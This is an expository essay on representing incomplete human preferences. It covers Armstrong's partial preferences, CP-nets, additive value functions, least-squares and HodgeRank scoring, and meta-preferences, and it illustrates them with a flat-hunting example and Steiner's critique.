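Armstrong soon found a simple preference that his definition could not express: "the more people smile, the better the world is". A partial preference of the first kind has only two foregrounds, so each world appears in at most one comparison. It can rank a world with three people smiling above the same world with two, but it cannot also rank the world with two above the same world with one. A person could state a separate preference for each step, but a hundred people would require a hundred partial preferences.

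In July 2019 he replaced the definition with a preorder, which can rank any number of worlds and still leave some pairs unranked. Let w(n, v) be a world in which n people smile and v describes everything else. The preference for smiles is the preorder in which w(n, v) ≤ w(m, u) exactly when v = u and n ≤ m. For each v, the worlds form a chain from no smiles to the maximum, and worlds in different chains are not ranked against each other. Any partial preference under the earlier definition is also a preorder, with chains of only two worlds.

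Preorders allow much more than this, and Armstrong came to think they allow too much. They can branch and rejoin in complicated ways, which makes it harder to turn them into numbers. They also treat circular preferences oddly. He imagines someone who thinks Australia's cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast. This person considers Perth nicer than Sydney, Darwin nicer than Perth, and Sydney nicer than Darwin. In a preorder, transitivity makes each city at least as good as every other, so all three are tied, even though this person strictly prefers the next city at every step.

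Armstrong's third definition, in *Toy model piece #4* (September 2019), starts with a finite set of worlds, W, and a subset of it, X. A one-to-one map l takes each world x in X to a world l(x) in W, and the person prefers x to l(x) for every x in X. The map represents the difference that the person cares about. If that difference is how many people are smiling, l(x) is x with one fewer person smiling. Applying l repeatedly gives a chain of worlds, each with one fewer smile than the last, until nobody is smiling. If l never leads to a world in X, every chain has only two worlds, and the definition reduces to the first one.

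The map takes each world to only one other and never takes two worlds to the same one, so the worlds it connects can form only chains and loops. A reader pointed out that a partial preference could be defined as a preorder made of separate chains and loops. Armstrong agreed that the two definitions were equivalent, but found the map more intuitive and closer to what people seem to have in their minds. He again gives every world in a loop the same value, even though the definition makes each one strictly better than the next.

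The map cannot take one world to two others, so it rules out some ordinary preferences. Another reader asked about someone who prefers apples to both bananas and peaches, which would require mapping the world with an apple to two different worlds. Armstrong answered by treating this as two partial preferences. That is reasonable, since the person may well have compared the fruits separately.

Smiles cause trouble in the other direction if it matters who is smiling. Suppose there are three people, and consider the three worlds in which exactly one of them smiles. Removing the smile leads to the same world each time, but a one-to-one map can take only one of the three worlds there. The definition works for smiles only if we describe worlds by how many people smile, or if we fix the order in which people stop smiling. A preorder can rank all three worlds above the one without smiles.

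Armstrong did not think any of these definitions was final. When he introduced preorders, he wrote that a better account would need evidence about how people model things in their minds. For a single judgement, the map is probably the best of the three, since it can express a scale without allowing much else. But several judgements together usually branch, as Ana's do, so a record of all of them has to be a preorder.

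### Where one split is not enough

The third definition has another advantage, which concerns the background. Suppose someone thinks a world with one more person is better, all else equal. The number of people is the foreground, and everything else is the background. Armstrong considers three backgrounds: an idyllic village, a human population confined to Earth, and a civilisation that spans many stars and includes people who exist as computer programs. The village can hold perhaps a few thousand people, and Earth perhaps trillions. The star-spanning civilisation could hold 10²⁰.

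The first definition requires every foreground to combine with every background, but an idyllic village of 10²⁰ people is not a possible world, because a place with that many people is not a village. No single division into "number of people" and "everything else" works for all three cases. The map avoids this problem because it only has to be defined on worlds that exist. It removes one person from any of these worlds, and each chain of worlds ends where its background has no room for more people. Worlds close to any particular world can still be divided into a foreground and a background, but the same division need not apply to very different worlds.

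This limits which worlds such a preference can rank. Someone who thinks one more person is better is not committed to the view that Earth with eight billion people is better than a village with a thousand. The two worlds belong to different chains, because adding people one at a time while keeping the background the same never turns one into the other.

Doyle and Wellman give a smaller example of the same difficulty. Five people are tall and thin, tall and trim, medium and thin, medium and trim, and short and fat. Taller is better and thinner is better. The last person is both the shortest and the fattest, but everyone else differs from them in both height and weight, so neither preference ranks them against anybody. We can rank them below the tall and trim person only if we add an imaginary person who is short and trim, who is worse than the tall and trim one and better than the short and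 fat one. This imaginary person is easy to accept, but a comparison that relied on an imaginary village with 10²⁰ inhabitants would be hard to interpret.

### Preferences that depend on a condition

So far Ana has said nothing about storage. When the elicitor asks, she says it depends on her commute. If it is short, she would cycle to work and so want a bicycle room, and if it is long, she would drive and so want a space for the car.

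The claim "a bicycle room is better, for every z" is false because z includes the commute. We could record two partial preferences, one for backgrounds with a short commute and one for backgrounds with a long commute. We could also use a single map that takes each flat with a short commute and a bicycle room to the same flat with a car space, and each flat with a long commute and a car space to the same flat with a bicycle room.

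Computer scientists have a more convenient notation for many such preferences at once, and Armstrong notes its similarity to his map. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, as Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004) describe it in *CP-nets*, is a diagram with a point for each feature. An arrow runs from one feature to another if the first affects which value of the second the person prefers. The first feature is then a parent of the second. Each feature has a table that gives the preferred order of its values for every combination of its parents' values, all else equal. Ana's CP-net has one arrow, from commute to storage, and these tables:

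| Feature | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Commute | None | Short over long |
| Noise | None | Quiet over noisy |
| Storage | Short commute | Bicycle room over car space |
| Storage | Long commute | Car space over bicycle room |

The tables stay short when each feature depends on few others. With 30 yes-or-no features, each with at most two parents, a person fills in at most 120 rows instead of ranking more than a billion outcomes. The elicitor still has to find out which features are parents of which. A condition that nobody thought to mention, such as Ana working at night, remains hidden in the range.

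Conditional preferences can rank more outcomes than a person expects. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a diner who prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and prefers white wine with fish soup but red wine with vegetable soup. These preferences rank all four dinners, from best to worst: fish soup with white wine, fish soup with red, vegetable soup with red, and vegetable soup with white. Fish soup with red ranks above vegetable soup with red because the diner prefers fish soup when the wine is the same. Having the preferred soup therefore matters more to the diner than having the wine that suits it.

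In a CP-net, missing the preferred value of a parent is worse than missing that of one of its children. In Ana's case, a short commute with a useless car space therefore beats a long commute with a useful one. She may not have meant this. When she said a short commute was better, she may have pictured cycling to work in one case and driving in the other, with the right storage each time. The elicitor should ask her about the two flats with car spaces before recording the preference as unconditional.

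Indifference needs even more care because it can contradict other preferences. Suppose Ana had said that she was indifferent between short and long commutes, all else equal, while still wanting storage to suit the commute. A short commute with a bicycle room would be better than a short commute with a car space, which would tie with a long commute with a car space. That would be better than a long commute with a bicycle room, which would tie with the first flat. The first flat would then be better than itself. If she only wants storage and commute to match, the elicitor should treat the two as a single feature with four values, or avoid the contradiction by leaving her view of the commute unrecorded.

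### The order on the eight flats

To find out how Ana's CP-net ranks flats, we start with one flat and improve one feature at a time. Each change, which Boutilier and colleagues call an improving flip, must follow one of the tables. If a series of improving flips leads from one flat to another, Ana prefers the second. For instance, take a noisy flat with a long commute and a bicycle room. Ana prefers a car space when the commute is long, so we first replace the bicycle room with a car space. We then shorten the commute and make the flat quiet. Now we can change the storage back to a bicycle room, because she prefers one when the commute is short.

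There are twelve pairs of flats that differ in one feature, and Ana's tables rank all of them. Transitivity supplies ten more comparisons. The result fits into a grid, with a letter for each flat:

| | Short commute, bicycle room | Short commute, car space | Long commute, car space | Long commute, bicycle room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | A | B | C | D |
| Noisy | E | F | G | H |

Ana prefers each flat to every flat that is further to the right, further down, or both. A is best and H is worst. Her statements now rank 22 of the 28 pairs, up from 10 before she mentioned storage.

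The six pairs still unranked are B and E, C and E, D and E, C and F, D and F, and D and G. In each pair, one flat is quieter and the other has a better combination of commute and storage. For example, C and F both have a car space, but C is quiet with a long commute and F is noisy with a short one. Improving flips can't lead from C to F, because noise would have to change from quiet to noisy at some point, which is never an improvement. They can't lead from F to C either, because the commute would have to change from short to long, which is also never an improvement.

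Boutilier and colleagues prove that this test is exact for a CP-net without loops. If no series of improving flips leads from one outcome to another, some complete ranking that fits all the tables ranks the first above the second. F and C are therefore unranked, and no further reasoning from the same tables could rank them.

The same number of features can leave more or fewer pairs unranked, depending on how the features are connected. In another of Boutilier and colleagues' dinners, the diner prefers meat to fish as a main course, wants fish soup with meat and vegetable soup with fish, and chooses the wine to go with the soup. This ranks 27 of the 28 pairs of dinners. The unranked pair is a dinner with only the main course wrong and a dinner with the right main course but the wrong soup and the wrong wine. The main course matters more than either of its descendants, but the tables don't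 determine whether it matters more than both together.

Two completions without ties fit that diner's tables, while fourteen fit Ana's. C comes above F in ten of Ana's fourteen. That doesn't make it likely that she prefers C, because the count depends on how many other flats lie above and below each of the two. It doesn't measure how she weighs sleep against travelling time.

### How hard the comparisons are

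Finding the best outcome is easy in a CP-net without loops. We set each feature to its preferred value, starting with parents and then moving to their children. For Ana, this gives a short commute, quiet and a bicycle room. If only flats with long commutes are available, we fix the commute first, and the same procedure gives a quiet flat with a car space. The work grows only in proportion to the number of features. Boutilier and colleagues describe a program that uses this method to display medical records. By default it hides a patient's CT scan and shows a processed version of an X-ray. If a viewer zooms in on part of the scan, the program keeps that choice fixed and rearranges the rest, showing the plain X-ray with a summary of the doctor's notes beside it.

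It can be much harder to tell whether a person prefers one given outcome to another, because we have to search for a series of improving flips and may choose a wrong one on the way. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, someone choosing evening dress prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. They want a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match and a white shirt if they don't. To show that they prefer a black jacket, white trousers and a white shirt to a white jacket, white trousers and a red shirt, we start with the second outfit and improve it one garment at a time until we reach the first. If we begin by changing the trousers to black, we can't reach the first outfit, because changing them back to white is not an improvement. If we begin by changing the jacket to black, the jacket and trousers no longer match, so changing the shirt to white is an improvement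 and gives us the first outfit.

The search can be very long when there are many features. Its length depends on the pattern of arrows, as the table shows for features with two values each.

| Pattern of arrows | Deciding whether one outcome beats another |
|---|---|
| A tree, in which each feature has at most one parent | About n² steps for n features |
| No loops, even if we ignore the direction of the arrows | Polynomial time, if there is a fixed limit on the number of parents |
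| At most one route along the arrows between any two features | NP-complete |
| Any pattern without loops | At least as hard as NP-complete problems; Boutilier and colleagues left the exact difficulty open |
| Any pattern, including loops | PSPACE-complete |

Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and no known method solves all of them quickly. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and computer scientists generally believe they are harder than NP-complete problems.

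Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2008) prove the result for loops in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*. They show that a CP-net is closely related to a planning problem in which each improving flip is an action and the better outcome is the goal. Checking whether a CP-net with loops is consistent is just as hard. Boutilier and colleagues prove that a CP-net without loops always has at least one completion, so there is no need to check its consistency.

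Boutilier and colleagues found it hard to think of sensible examples of loops, because a loop implies that all the features in it are equally important. Goldsmith and colleagues disagree, and give the example of a diner who wants red wine with meat and meat with red wine, but white wine with fish and fish with white wine. The choices of wine and food depend on each other, and no CP-net without a loop gives the same preferences. The example is ordinary enough to be hard to dismiss, though one could avoid the loop by treating wine and food as a single choice among four meals. Some loops produce contradictions. If Ana wanted a bicycle room with a short commute and a car space with a long one, but preferred a long commute whenever she had a bicycle room and a short one whenever she had a car space, she could improve one feature at a time forever and keep returning to the same flat.

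Ana's CP-net has no loops and no feature with more than one parent, so it belongs in the first row of the table. Comparing two outcomes in such a net would take on the order of 900 steps, even with 30 features. Nets in which features have many parents could be impractical to search.

Sorting a list of outcomes is easier than finding out which ones a person prefers. For any two outcomes in a CP-net without loops, a program can quickly find at least one order that is consistent with the tables, and Boutilier and colleagues show how to sort a whole list in this way. A shop could use the method to display its products. But like numbers assigned to an incomplete ranking, a sorted list doesn't show which pairs the customer has left unranked.

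## Combining comparisons into one numerical scale

Ana's statements rank 22 of the 28 pairs of flats, but anyone searching on her behalf would find one number per flat easier to use. We could score each feature separately and add the scores, or we could find the numbers that best fit her comparisons. Either method also orders the six pairs that Ana has not ranked, so it matters where that order comes from.

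### When scores can be added

An additive value function scores each feature of an option with a separate rule and adds the scores. The option's total value is v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ), where xᵢ is the option's level on feature i and vᵢ is the scoring rule for that feature. Analysts use such functions for large decisions. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, mention one with 134 features that analysts built to compare 43 proposed systems for the US Air Force.

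Adding scores is correct only if every set of features is preferentially independent, meaning that the person ranks combinations of those features the same way whatever values the options share on the rest. Decision analysts call such features mutually preferentially independent. The condition is necessary because the scores of shared values cancel when two options are compared. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that it is also sufficient for three or more features, given a complete and transitive ranking and some continuity conditions. Thirty features have over a billion subsets, but the economist W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that it is enough to check a chain of 29 overlapping pairs.

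With only two features, such as rent and commute, we need one more condition. Suppose Ana is indifferent between these flats:

- one at $1,000 with a 30-minute commute and one at $1,100 with a 20-minute commute
- one at $1,100 with a 50-minute commute and one at $1,300 with a 30-minute commute

The first answer means she would pay $100 to cut her commute from 30 minutes to 20, and the second means she would pay another $200 to cut it from 50 to 30. If her scores add, she must also be indifferent between a flat at $1,000 with a 50-minute commute and one at $1,300 with a 20-minute commute, a requirement called the Thomsen condition. With three or more features, the condition normally follows from independence, provided we can adjust each feature finely enough to balance a change in another. Gonzales gives an example in which only two features are adjustable in this way and the condition doesn't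 follow.

Ana's preference about storage rules out separate scores for her three features, because a bicycle room would need a higher score than a car space when the commute is short and a lower one when it is long.

We can avoid this by treating commute and storage as one feature with four values. We can give a short commute with a bicycle room a score of 3, a short commute with a car space 2, a long commute with a car space 1, and a long commute with a bicycle room 0. If quiet adds 1.5, a quiet flat with a long commute and a car space scores 2.5, and a noisy one with a short commute and a car space scores 2. If quiet adds only 0.5, the first flat scores 1.5 and the second still scores 2. Both sets of scores fit all 22 comparisons. Because noise has only two values, we can find additive scores for each of the fourteen completions without ties. To choose between them, we need to know how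 strong Ana's preferences are.

Asking about strength of preference is harder than it looks. Analysts often find the scores for a feature by asking which value lies halfway between the worst and the best. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life at q × √l × u(c), where q is health on a scale from 0.2 to 1, l is up to 50 years of life, and u(c) depends on consumption. These features are mutually preferentially independent, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Asked which level of health is halfway between 0.2 and 1, this person would naturally say 0.6. But the halfway point in the additive function is about 0.45, because the person would give up as many years of life to go from 0.2 to 0.45 as to go from 0.45 to 1. Starting from 50 years, they would give up 40 for either improvement.

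An analyst who accepts the natural answers can get the ranking wrong. If health and years have equal weight, the resulting scores rank two years in perfect health above eighteen years at half health, although this person prefers the eighteen years.

Some decision theorists doubt that questions about strength of preference have a clear meaning, since these questions don't correspond to any choice. The economist Mark Machina wrote that he would respond to such a question by asking what it meant. Ana's dollar amounts are easier to interpret because each one describes a trade she might make.

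### How people combine features

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) tested a more flexible additive model using the choices of 15 people in one study and 40 in another. Participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the first study, the patients differed in their number of dependents, the years of life they would gain, how much they drank and how many crimes they had committed.

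The model first edits each feature with a rule it learns from that person's choices, then adds the edited scores. A rule might ignore a feature, give less credit for each additional unit, or count only whether the feature passes a threshold. The rule for one feature can also depend on another, as Ana's rule for storage depends on her commute.

The table gives the average share of new choices that some of the models predicted correctly. The simulated people followed rules that Cousins and colleagues wrote, such as giving a point to any patient who had dependents or had waited more than six years. The weighted sum multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds the results.

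| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Weighted sum (logistic) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

One participant, P4, cared most about dependents and drinking and almost ignored crimes. Going from no dependents to one mattered much more than going from one to two. Years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents, so P4's preferences fail independence in the same way as Ana's.

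For the real participants, the two-stage model predicted barely better than a weighted sum. For P4 the figures were 78% and 76%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Prediction alone therefore doesn't establish that people edit features and then add them up. The better evidence is that the learned rules resemble those people described in earlier interviews, and that the method recovered the simulated people's rules.

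### Adding up separate comparisons

Armstrong starts from partial preferences, so he needs a method that works when nobody has supplied a list of features and scores. He first tried turning each partial preference into a small utility function over all worlds and adding these functions together. In *Toy model piece #5*, he explains why this fails. Suppose a person has five partial preferences of equal weight: A over C, A over B, B over C, B over D, and B over E. Each one gives +1/2 to the better world, −1/2 to the worse one and 0 to the rest. C then totals −1, and D and E each total −1/2. A totals 1 because it is better in two comparisons, but B also totals 1 because it is better in three and worse in one. The sum therefore ranks A and B equally, even though the person prefers A to B.

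A and B therefore tie, although the person said that A is better. If the person also said that B is better than some new world F, B would rank above A, because the method rewards B for appearing in many comparisons.

Adding also counts the same information twice. If the only comparisons are A over B and B over C, the gap between A and C is 1. Including A over C, which already follows from the other two, widens the gap to 2.

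This happens because adding treats missing comparisons as indifference. If we counted every pair the person had not compared as a tie, and then found the numbers that best fit all ten pairs, we would get the same totals divided by 2.5.

### Fitting the numbers by least squares

Armstrong's replacement uses only the comparisons the person made. A preference of weight w for H over G sets a target: the utility of H should exceed that of G by w. When the targets conflict, we choose the utility function U that makes the following sum as small as possible, where preference i is for Hᵢ over Gᵢ and has weight wᵢ:

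Σ wᵢ × (U(Hᵢ) − U(Gᵢ) − wᵢ)²

If a partial preference contains several comparisons, as a scale of smiling people does, the method averages their squared errors, so a long scale counts no more than a short one of the same weight.

In the example every weight is 1. Only differences matter, so we can set B to 0. D and E appear in one comparison each, and giving both −1 fits those comparisons exactly. We then have to minimise

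(A − C − 1)² + (A − 1)² + (−C − 1)²

Setting the derivatives for A and C to zero gives 2A − C = 2 and 2C − A = −2, so A = 2/3 and C = −2/3.

| World | Adding | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2/3 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −2/3 |
| D | −1/2 | −1 |
| E | −1/2 | −1 |

A is now above B, and a new comparison of B with F would not change that. The gap between A and C is 4/3, a compromise between the 1 from the direct comparison and the 2 from going through B. But C is also above D and E, although the person never compared C with either.

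*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) presents a similar method, now known as HodgeRank, for ranking things like films from incomplete ratings. The method uses a graph with a point for each option and a line for each pair that someone has compared. Each line has a number for the strength of the preference, and least squares finds the scores whose differences come closest to these numbers. These scores are much easier to compute than the ranking that disagrees with the fewest comparisons.

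The method also measures how badly the scores fit the comparisons. Jiang and colleagues call the leftover error, or residual, a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. We can trace this error by adding up the strengths of the preferences around a triangle, counting a preference as negative if we follow it backwards. If scores fit the comparisons exactly, the total is zero. For a cycle such as A over B, B over C and C over A, each of strength 1, the total is 3. Least squares then gives all three options the same score, and the squared errors also sum to 3. The car buyer who compares speed, safety and looks in turn would get this result if the three preferences were equally strong.

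In Armstrong's example, the triangle total is 1 and the squared errors sum to 1/3. The person ranks A, B and C consistently, but the preferences for A over B and B over C each have strength 1, so the preference for A over C would need strength 2 for the error to be zero, and it only has strength 1. A residual can therefore come from mismatched strengths as well as from circular preferences.

We can use the same method on Ana's flats. Her tables rank twelve pairs that differ in one feature. If all twelve preferences have strength 1 and the worst flat scores 0, the scores are:

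| | Short commute, bicycle room | Short commute, car space | Long commute, car space | Long commute, bicycle room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Noisy | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

A quiet flat with a long commute and a car space scores 1.5, and a noisy flat with a short commute and a car space scores 1. The method ranks the quiet flat first, even though Ana gave conflicting answers about a quiet flat with a long commute and a noisy one with a short commute. This ranking depends on our assumption that all her preferences were equally strong. If quiet were worth less than half as much to her, the noisy flat would come first.

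The fit is imperfect even though Ana's preferences contain no cycle. Changing the storage, then the commute, then the storage again leads from a short commute with a bicycle room to a long commute with one. These three steps each have strength 1, so they add up to 3, but the direct comparison has strength 1 and the fitted gap is 1.5. Checking triangles would not reveal this mismatch, because comparisons that change one yes-or-no feature at a time never form a triangle. An elicitor should look at the whole residual, which also includes the errors around longer loops.

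Armstrong's formula uses each weight twice, as the target distance and as the importance of reaching it. He argues that a weak preference usually means both that one option is only slightly better and that the person doesn't much mind which they get. Jiang and colleagues keep the two separate, with one number for the strength of a preference and another for how many people compared the pair.

Using the weight twice gives strong answers more influence. Ana's two answers, $60 a month for the noisy flat and $90 for the quiet one, average to $15 for the quiet flat, but Armstrong's formula gives $30. HodgeRank averages the answers for each pair before it fits scores, so it would give $15 with a residual of zero, even though her two answers conflict.

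The fitted numbers can reverse a comparison the person made. Suppose Ana prefers flat P to flat Q by $10, flat R to P by $100 and flat R to Q by $50. The order R, P, Q agrees with all three statements. But the last two imply that Q is $50 better than P, and the formula gives them more weight, so it puts Q about $36 above P. That may be right if her mild preference for P was a slip, but the result is not a completion, because it contradicts something she said. If the statements contain no cycle, we could prevent this by allowing only numbers that keep every stated order, as Armstrong had done in an earlier method for single preorders.

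### Groups that no comparison links

Least squares determines the scores only within a group of worlds that comparisons connect, directly or through other worlds. If the person had only the preferences for A over C and B over D, there would be three groups: A and C, B and D, and E alone. We could add any number to all the scores in one group without changing the errors. Armstrong makes the answer unique by giving every group the same average. A and B then get 1/2, C and D get −1/2, and E gets 0.

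The method's most serious fault is that it can score a bad world above a much better one when no preference compares the two. One commenter imagined a person with two partial preferences. If everyone has enough food, water and shelter, this person would like people to have more social connection. If the person were living in extreme poverty, they would prefer a country with a good safety net. No comparison links the comfortable worlds to the destitute ones, so the method makes them equally good on average. Suppose each preference has three levels, scored −1, 0 and 1. Extreme poverty with a good safety net then scores 1, and a world that meets everyone's needs and has a moderate amount of social connection scores 0.

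When a reader asked why the averages should be equal, Armstrong replied that we have no information that distinguishes the groups. He also pointed to what happens if we later add a utility function that does. Equal averages are a reasonable starting point if other preferences will separate the groups, but until then the numbers look like a judgement the person never made. Reporting a separate scale for each group would be safer.

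The same problem appears in Armstrong's longer example, an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs ("bleggs") and red cubes ("rubes"). The robot dislikes each step an object takes along a conveyor belt towards the exit. It has no preference between a blegg being on the belt and being on the floor. Common sense suggests a blegg should score 0 at the start of the belt and fall to −4 when it leaves the room. Setting the averages equal instead gives the blegg a positive score at the start and −2 at the exit, so the robot appears to value having a blegg on the belt.

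A single comparison is enough to link two groups if it is the right one. Suppose the elicitor asks the person to compare the middle levels of the two groups, and the person prefers the comfortable world with a strength of 1. All the comfortable worlds then move up by 1 relative to the destitute ones. A comfortable world with little social connection now scores 0, which is still below extreme poverty with a good safety net, which scores 1. It is better to ask about the worst comfortable world and the best destitute one. If the person prefers the comfortable world, all the comfortable worlds move above all the destitute ones.

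Linking k groups takes at least k − 1 comparisons. With only that many, the scale fits every comparison exactly, so a careless answer would shift a whole group without causing a detectable inconsistency. The elicitor should therefore ask for at least two comparisons between important groups, using different worlds, and check whether they agree.

Ana's flats had this problem before she mentioned storage. Her preferences about commute and noise linked the four flats with bicycle rooms to one another and the four with car spaces to one another, but no preference linked the two groups. Giving both groups the same average score would have represented her as indifferent between a bicycle room and a car space.

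### Letting preferences change the weights

Ana might wish noise bothered her less. Armstrong lets meta-preferences like this one raise or lower the weights of ordinary preferences before he combines them.

His robot, for example, has three preferences about where a rube goes: the rube bin over the blegg bin (weight 20), the rube bin over the floor (weight 12), and the floor over the blegg bin (weight 12). Its preferences about bleggs mirror these, with weights of 17, 9 and 9. Least squares gives putting a rube in the right bin a value of 10.46 and putting a blegg in the right bin a value of 8.60, relative to leaving the object on the floor.

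The robot also has a meta-preference, of weight 1, that its preferences about rubes and bleggs should be symmetric. This moves each weight by 1 towards the matching one, giving 19, 11 and 11 for rubes and 18, 10 and 10 for bleggs. Fitting again gives about 9.84 and 9.22, so the gap shrinks from 1.86 to 0.62. A second meta-preference, of weight 2, is that only the bins should matter. It removes the robot's preferences about the belt, which have weights of 2 and 1, along with the strange scores for bleggs.

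A meta-preference doesn't automatically override the preference it is about. If Ana mildly wishes that noise bothered her less, that only slightly reduces the weight of her strong preference for a quiet flat. Meta-preferences also can't link separate groups, because changing the weight of a comparison doesn't create a new comparison.

Some meta-preferences concern the method itself. For example, a person might want a preference to count for less if its weight varies a lot from one answer to the next. Armstrong arranges meta-preferences in levels, so each affects only those on lower levels. This excludes preferences that refer to themselves, such as a simple meta-preference for giving less weight to all simple meta-preferences. He has no full solution for these, or for people's common tendency to reject any account of their values because someone else produced it.

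### Whether the scale is worth building

Armstrong wants a utility function because he expects inconsistent preferences to drift once an agent can change them, as in his dessert example. He thinks human preferences will probably become fixed before long, so he would rather choose a stable set of values deliberately than let preferences drift into one. Utility functions are also easier to transfer from one agent or situation to another.

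A stable utility function can still be wrong. One that ranks extreme poverty with a safety net above a comfortable world is just as stable as one that doesn't. If the method fills gaps badly, the mistakes become permanent because the function is stable.

In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Charlie Steiner, who also works on how AI could learn human values, compares Armstrong's plan to early work on image recognition, in which researchers designed features by hand. Larger models with more computing power and almost no hand-designed features eventually did better. Steiner suspects that a list of understandable parts, such as partial preferences, weights and levels of meta-preference, will fare no better than hand-designed features did.

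The kidney study offers some evidence on the other side, since a model with simple, readable parts predicted people's choices at least as well as a neural network. But the researchers had chosen four or five features in advance, whereas Armstrong's method has to identify which features a person is thinking about. Steiner expects this to be most of the difficulty. The elicitor needs to know both the person's answer and the mental model behind it, which may already require a good general understanding of people.

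Steiner also distrusts meta-preferences, because people often state principles about how to reason that would be disastrous if applied. The method relies on separate short episodes of questioning, with no overall model of the person to keep the results consistent. He would prefer an AI that models people the way people model one another.

In the discussion under Steiner's post, one reader argues that machine learning has to solve the problem of generalising well anyway. The reader suggests that a system could find every reasonable generalisation of a person's answers, construct cases where those generalisations disagree, and ask the person about them. Steiner replies that people may be unable to say reliably what they value, even with prompting, and that they often give contradictory answers about unfamiliar cases. The reader's suggestion seems sound for choosing a flat, because the elicitor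 can ask about pairs of flats that different completions rank differently. A third participant worries that a large model might represent people's preferences in a form they could not inspect, which would make them less willing to accept it.

### Asserting only what every completion agrees on

A more cautious approach is to say that a person prefers one option to another only if the first ranks higher in every completion of their stated preferences. Least squares scores all eight of Ana's flats, but this approach ranks only the 22 pairs whose order follows from her statements, because the order of the other six pairs varies between completions.

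If we allow every possible completion, we can infer only the preferences that transitivity already implies. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that any transitive strict ranking without loops has a completion, and for any unranked pair, some completions put one option higher and some put the other higher. To infer more, we have to assume something about the person that rules out some completions.

George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, study one such assumption, that people compare options on the most important feature first and consider the next only if there is a tie. Suppose someone would rather save one adult and four children from an accident than two adults, three children and three dogs. If each step considers a single feature, and more is always better, the number of children must come first, because the second group has more adults and more dogs.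 This person would therefore save five children rather than five adults, four children and five dogs.

That is a lot to infer from one answer, and the inference no longer follows if we change the assumption slightly. George and Ozaki also allow a step to combine features. The person might first compare the total number of humans, which is five in both of the original groups, and then the number of children. This rule fits the same answer, but now the person would save the five adults and four children, because that group has nine humans rather than five. The conclusions shared by all completions therefore depend heavily on which completions we allow.

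George and Ozaki focus mainly on people who disagree. They define a middle ground as a largest consistent set of statements, each of which follows from at least one person's preferences and contradicts no single statement by anyone else. If everyone's statements are consistent together, the middle ground contains all of them. Otherwise there may be several middle grounds or none.

We could treat Ana's conflicting answers as those of two people. Both accept her tables, but one prefers a noisy flat with a short commute to a quiet flat with a long commute when both have a car space, and the other prefers the reverse. The middle ground includes no preference between these two flats. It does include a preference for that noisy flat over a quiet flat with a long commute and a bicycle room. This follows from the first person's preferences, and no statement by the second contradicts it. But the second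 person's preferences don't imply it, so a middle ground is less cautious than inference from all completions.

Economists often assume instead that preferences are convex, meaning that a mixture of two options is at least as good as the worse of the two. Suppose one flat costs $1,000 with a 50-minute commute, another costs $1,300 with a 20-minute commute, and Ana prefers both to a third flat. If her preferences are convex, she must also prefer a flat she has never considered, at $1,150 with a 35-minute commute, to the third one.

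*Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2026) shows how to test whether a person's weak and strict comparisons have a convex completion. For any finite set of options, convexity and the weak comparisons determine which alternatives must be at least as good as the worst option in the set. At least one option must be able to be the worst, meaning that the person doesn't strictly prefer it to any of those alternatives. A direct test would check every set that can be formed from the options on the better side of a strict comparison. With 20 such options there are about a million sets, but the paper gives a procedure that needs at most 20 checks.

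We can use the same test to check whether all convex completions make X at least as good as Y. We add a strict preference for Y over X and run the test on the enlarged set of comparisons. If that set has no convex completion, then every convex completion of the original set makes X at least as good as Y.

Convexity doesn't help with the eight flats, because there is nothing halfway between a bicycle room and a car space. The assumption can also be false. Someone who would enjoy living in the city centre or deep in the countryside may dislike the suburbs in between. Before using convexity to fill gaps, the elicitor should ask about a few intermediate options.

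## Valuing propositions instead of complete worlds

Armstrong's least-squares method assigns numbers to whole worlds, but nobody who compares two flats has a whole world in mind. "A quiet flat with a short commute" leaves nearly everything open, including who lives next door and whether the roof leaks. An alternative is to assign value to descriptions like this one, without valuing complete worlds. Decision theorists have developed a theory of this kind, which averages over the possible backgrounds. A partial preference holds the background fixed, so the two can rank the same options differently.

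### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage faced the problem of detail when he built his theory of choice under uncertainty. In it, a state is a description of the world that omits nothing relevant, a consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. Taken literally, the theory requires people to consider every possible state and choose one plan for the rest of their lives. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) calls this "utterly ridiculous" and adds that nobody could plan even a picnic that way. People have to work in a small world, which keeps only a few distinctions.

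Each state of a small world corresponds to many states of a larger one. If the small world contains only the brown egg in a box of twelve, "the brown egg is rotten" covers 2^11, or 2,048, states of the whole box. If Ana's life has 30 yes-or-no features, each of her eight flats covers 2^27 outcomes, about 134 million.

The consequences are bundles too, even when they look like sure things. Savage imagines Jones choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. The value of the convertible depends on whether Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and the value of the money depends on illness in the family and on inflation.

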